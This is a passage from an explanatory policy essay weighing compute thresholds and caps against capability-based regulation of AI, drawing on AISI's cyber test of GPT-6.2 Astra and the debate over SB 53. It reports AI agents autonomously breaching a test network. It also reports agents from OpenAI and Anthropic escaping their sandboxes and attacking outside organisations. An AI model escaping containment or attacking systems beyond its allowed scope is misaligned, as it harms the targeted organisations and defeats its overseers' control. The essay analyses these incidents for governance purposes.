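AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards off and without an internet connection. The network's machines had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to attacks. Some standard Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, but it did not give them login details.

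These conditions made the task easier than attacking a well-defended company, but AISI considers the results a minimum because better supporting software, a larger budget or human help could improve them. A separate set of tests shows a less abrupt change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on hard challenges rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and that neither model solved any of the hardest challenges. The jump from no successes to complete success on Zero Energy therefore partly reflects that test's difficulty.

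The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens. If the model had 100 billion active parameters, which is only an assumption, this would be about 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly four hours on one H100 at peak speed. A budget of 10^21 FLOP would cover 68 such runs. A cap low enough to prevent even one such run would also stop many legitimate jobs of the same length.

Higher resource use did not mean greater danger, either. A limit of $300 per run would have stopped the typical run of GPT-6 Astra but not that of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which did the same job for less. Costs also varied between runs of the same model. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model's fastest run cost about $50, less than a third of the median. If GPT-5.6 Sol used 73.1 million tokens, the token meter would show the same number whether the attack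 succeeded or failed.

Some company rules already refer directly to what a model can do. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk partly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Whether a model reaches this level depends on its performance, regardless of how much compute went into it.

### From a capable model to actual damage

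A capability causes damage only if someone or something uses it. Safeguards and monitoring hinder misuse of public AI services, and an attacker would also have to get into a real network and avoid its defenders. A compute meter records none of these barriers. It would show the same reading whether a security team was using the model to test its own network or a criminal was using it to attack someone else's.

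The damage also depends on the target. Engadget describes an AI-powered hack that left some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions unavailable for days. The harm from such an outage depends largely on how many people need the services and how quickly staff can restore them, and the attackers' token count would not measure either.

Some harmful actions begin inside a developer's own tests. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations. Having a device attest whether the agent stayed in its sandbox, as Chandra and colleagues propose, would have been far more useful here than having it attest the amount of compute. But the attestation would have to cover what the agent did, because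 a signed statement that the sandbox was running doesn't prove that nothing escaped from it.

SB 53 selects models by number of operations, but according to CalMatters it defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as 50 or more deaths or over $1 billion of theft or damage. Developers must report only fairly severe incidents, and campaigners want the law to cover more events like the recent hackings. The law has to define which harms count even when everyone agrees on what happened.

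In November 2026, a panel of experts convened by California's governor recommended using compute figures alongside other evidence. Under the proposal, developers would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and independent auditors would test their models (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). The compute figure could indicate how much a company was automating its research, but auditors would still have to judge whether this was dangerous.

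### The case for a crude measure

Heim and Koessler favor compute as a first filter mainly because a regulator can get the figure early. A developer can estimate a run's FLOP before it starts, but can't test a model's capabilities until the model is at least partly trained, and doesn't know how many people will use it until after release. Calculating compute also costs little, and cloud companies can help check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold mostly spares small companies.

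They would also let regulators impose precautions based on compute alone, provided that developers could drop those precautions if later tests showed they were unnecessary.

In 2024 Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, published a critique called *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that thresholds of the kind governments had adopted would probably fail to reduce risk. Heim and Koessler replied that she had paid too little attention to what a threshold is for, since a first filter doesn't have to measure risk accurately. Later evidence supports several of her points:

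| Hooker's argument | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds go out of date | Strong support. Most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 operations |
| Developers can improve models in ways that training compute misses | Strong support for counts of pre-training alone. o1 and o3 improved at almost the same pretraining loss |
| Nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale | Support. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand, and AISI had expected Zero Energy to withstand every model released in 2026 |
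| Thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk | Unsettled. It depends on what the regulator does after a model crosses one, and on how many dangerous models stay below it |

Heim and Koessler anticipated that better algorithms would weaken the link between a fixed threshold and risk, but they expected the change to be gradual. A sixfold improvement each year is gradual enough for a regulator to respond, but the regulator would have to divide the threshold by six every year to keep it at the same level of capability. Each reduction would bring in more small developers, many of whose models might be harmless. Heim and Koessler mention this as a reason to raise thresholds instead, and don't think the right direction is obvious.

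California's expert advisers also concluded in 2025 that size alone should not determine which models to regulate. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that they wanted regulators to consider risk evaluations and a model's "downstream footprint" too. Regulators might otherwise overlook a small model used in millions of products.

A compute cap needs its own justification, such as limiting how much or how fast an AI system can act, because the arguments for using compute as a first filter don't automatically apply to a cap. If a filter selects a harmless model, its developer has to do some extra testing, but a cap would prevent that model from existing. Both miss dangerous models that stay below the compute threshold.

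### Which harms grow with use

A cap is most useful against harms that require more computation for each additional victim or attempt. We can sort some common examples accordingly:

| Harm | Does it grow with resource use? | What a cap can do |
|---|---|---|
| Individually written scam messages | Roughly in proportion to the number of messages | Limit the number of people who receive them |
| Attacks by a model that usually fails | The chance of at least one success grows | Reduce the number of attempts |
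| Attacks on many networks at once | Yes, with the number of copies | Limit how many copies run at the same time |
| Unfair decisions about benefits | The number may grow, but the unfairness of each doesn't | Limit fair and unfair decisions alike |
| Deleting the only copy of a hospital's records | No, one action is enough | Very little |
| Publishing dangerous information | Not after publication | Nothing once other people have it |

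If a scam message takes 1,000 tokens, a daily cap of 50 million tokens limits the sender to 50,000 messages a day. But the sender could ask the model for one good template and use ordinary software to insert the names, which would remove most of the protection.

Suppose a model makes n attempts, each succeeding with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 1 per cent, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance and ten give less than 10 per cent, so limiting attempts greatly lowers the chance of success. If a model succeeds nearly every time, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy, one attempt is usually enough, and the limit prevents only further attacks.

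Preventing further attacks can still be valuable. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run averaged about 1,300 tokens per second, so an operator limited to 13,000 tokens per second could run about ten copies at once. Attacking 100 similar networks would then take more than six days, compared with about 15 hours for an operator with enough chips and no limit. The extra days would give defenders time to notice the first attacks and protect the remaining networks, unless the agent could save what it had learned and repeat the attack with an ordinary program.

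A budget large enough for useful work can't protect against an agent that can do irreversible damage with a single action, because even a small job may take more tokens than that action. A regulator has to decide beforehand whether such an agent may run and what it may access.
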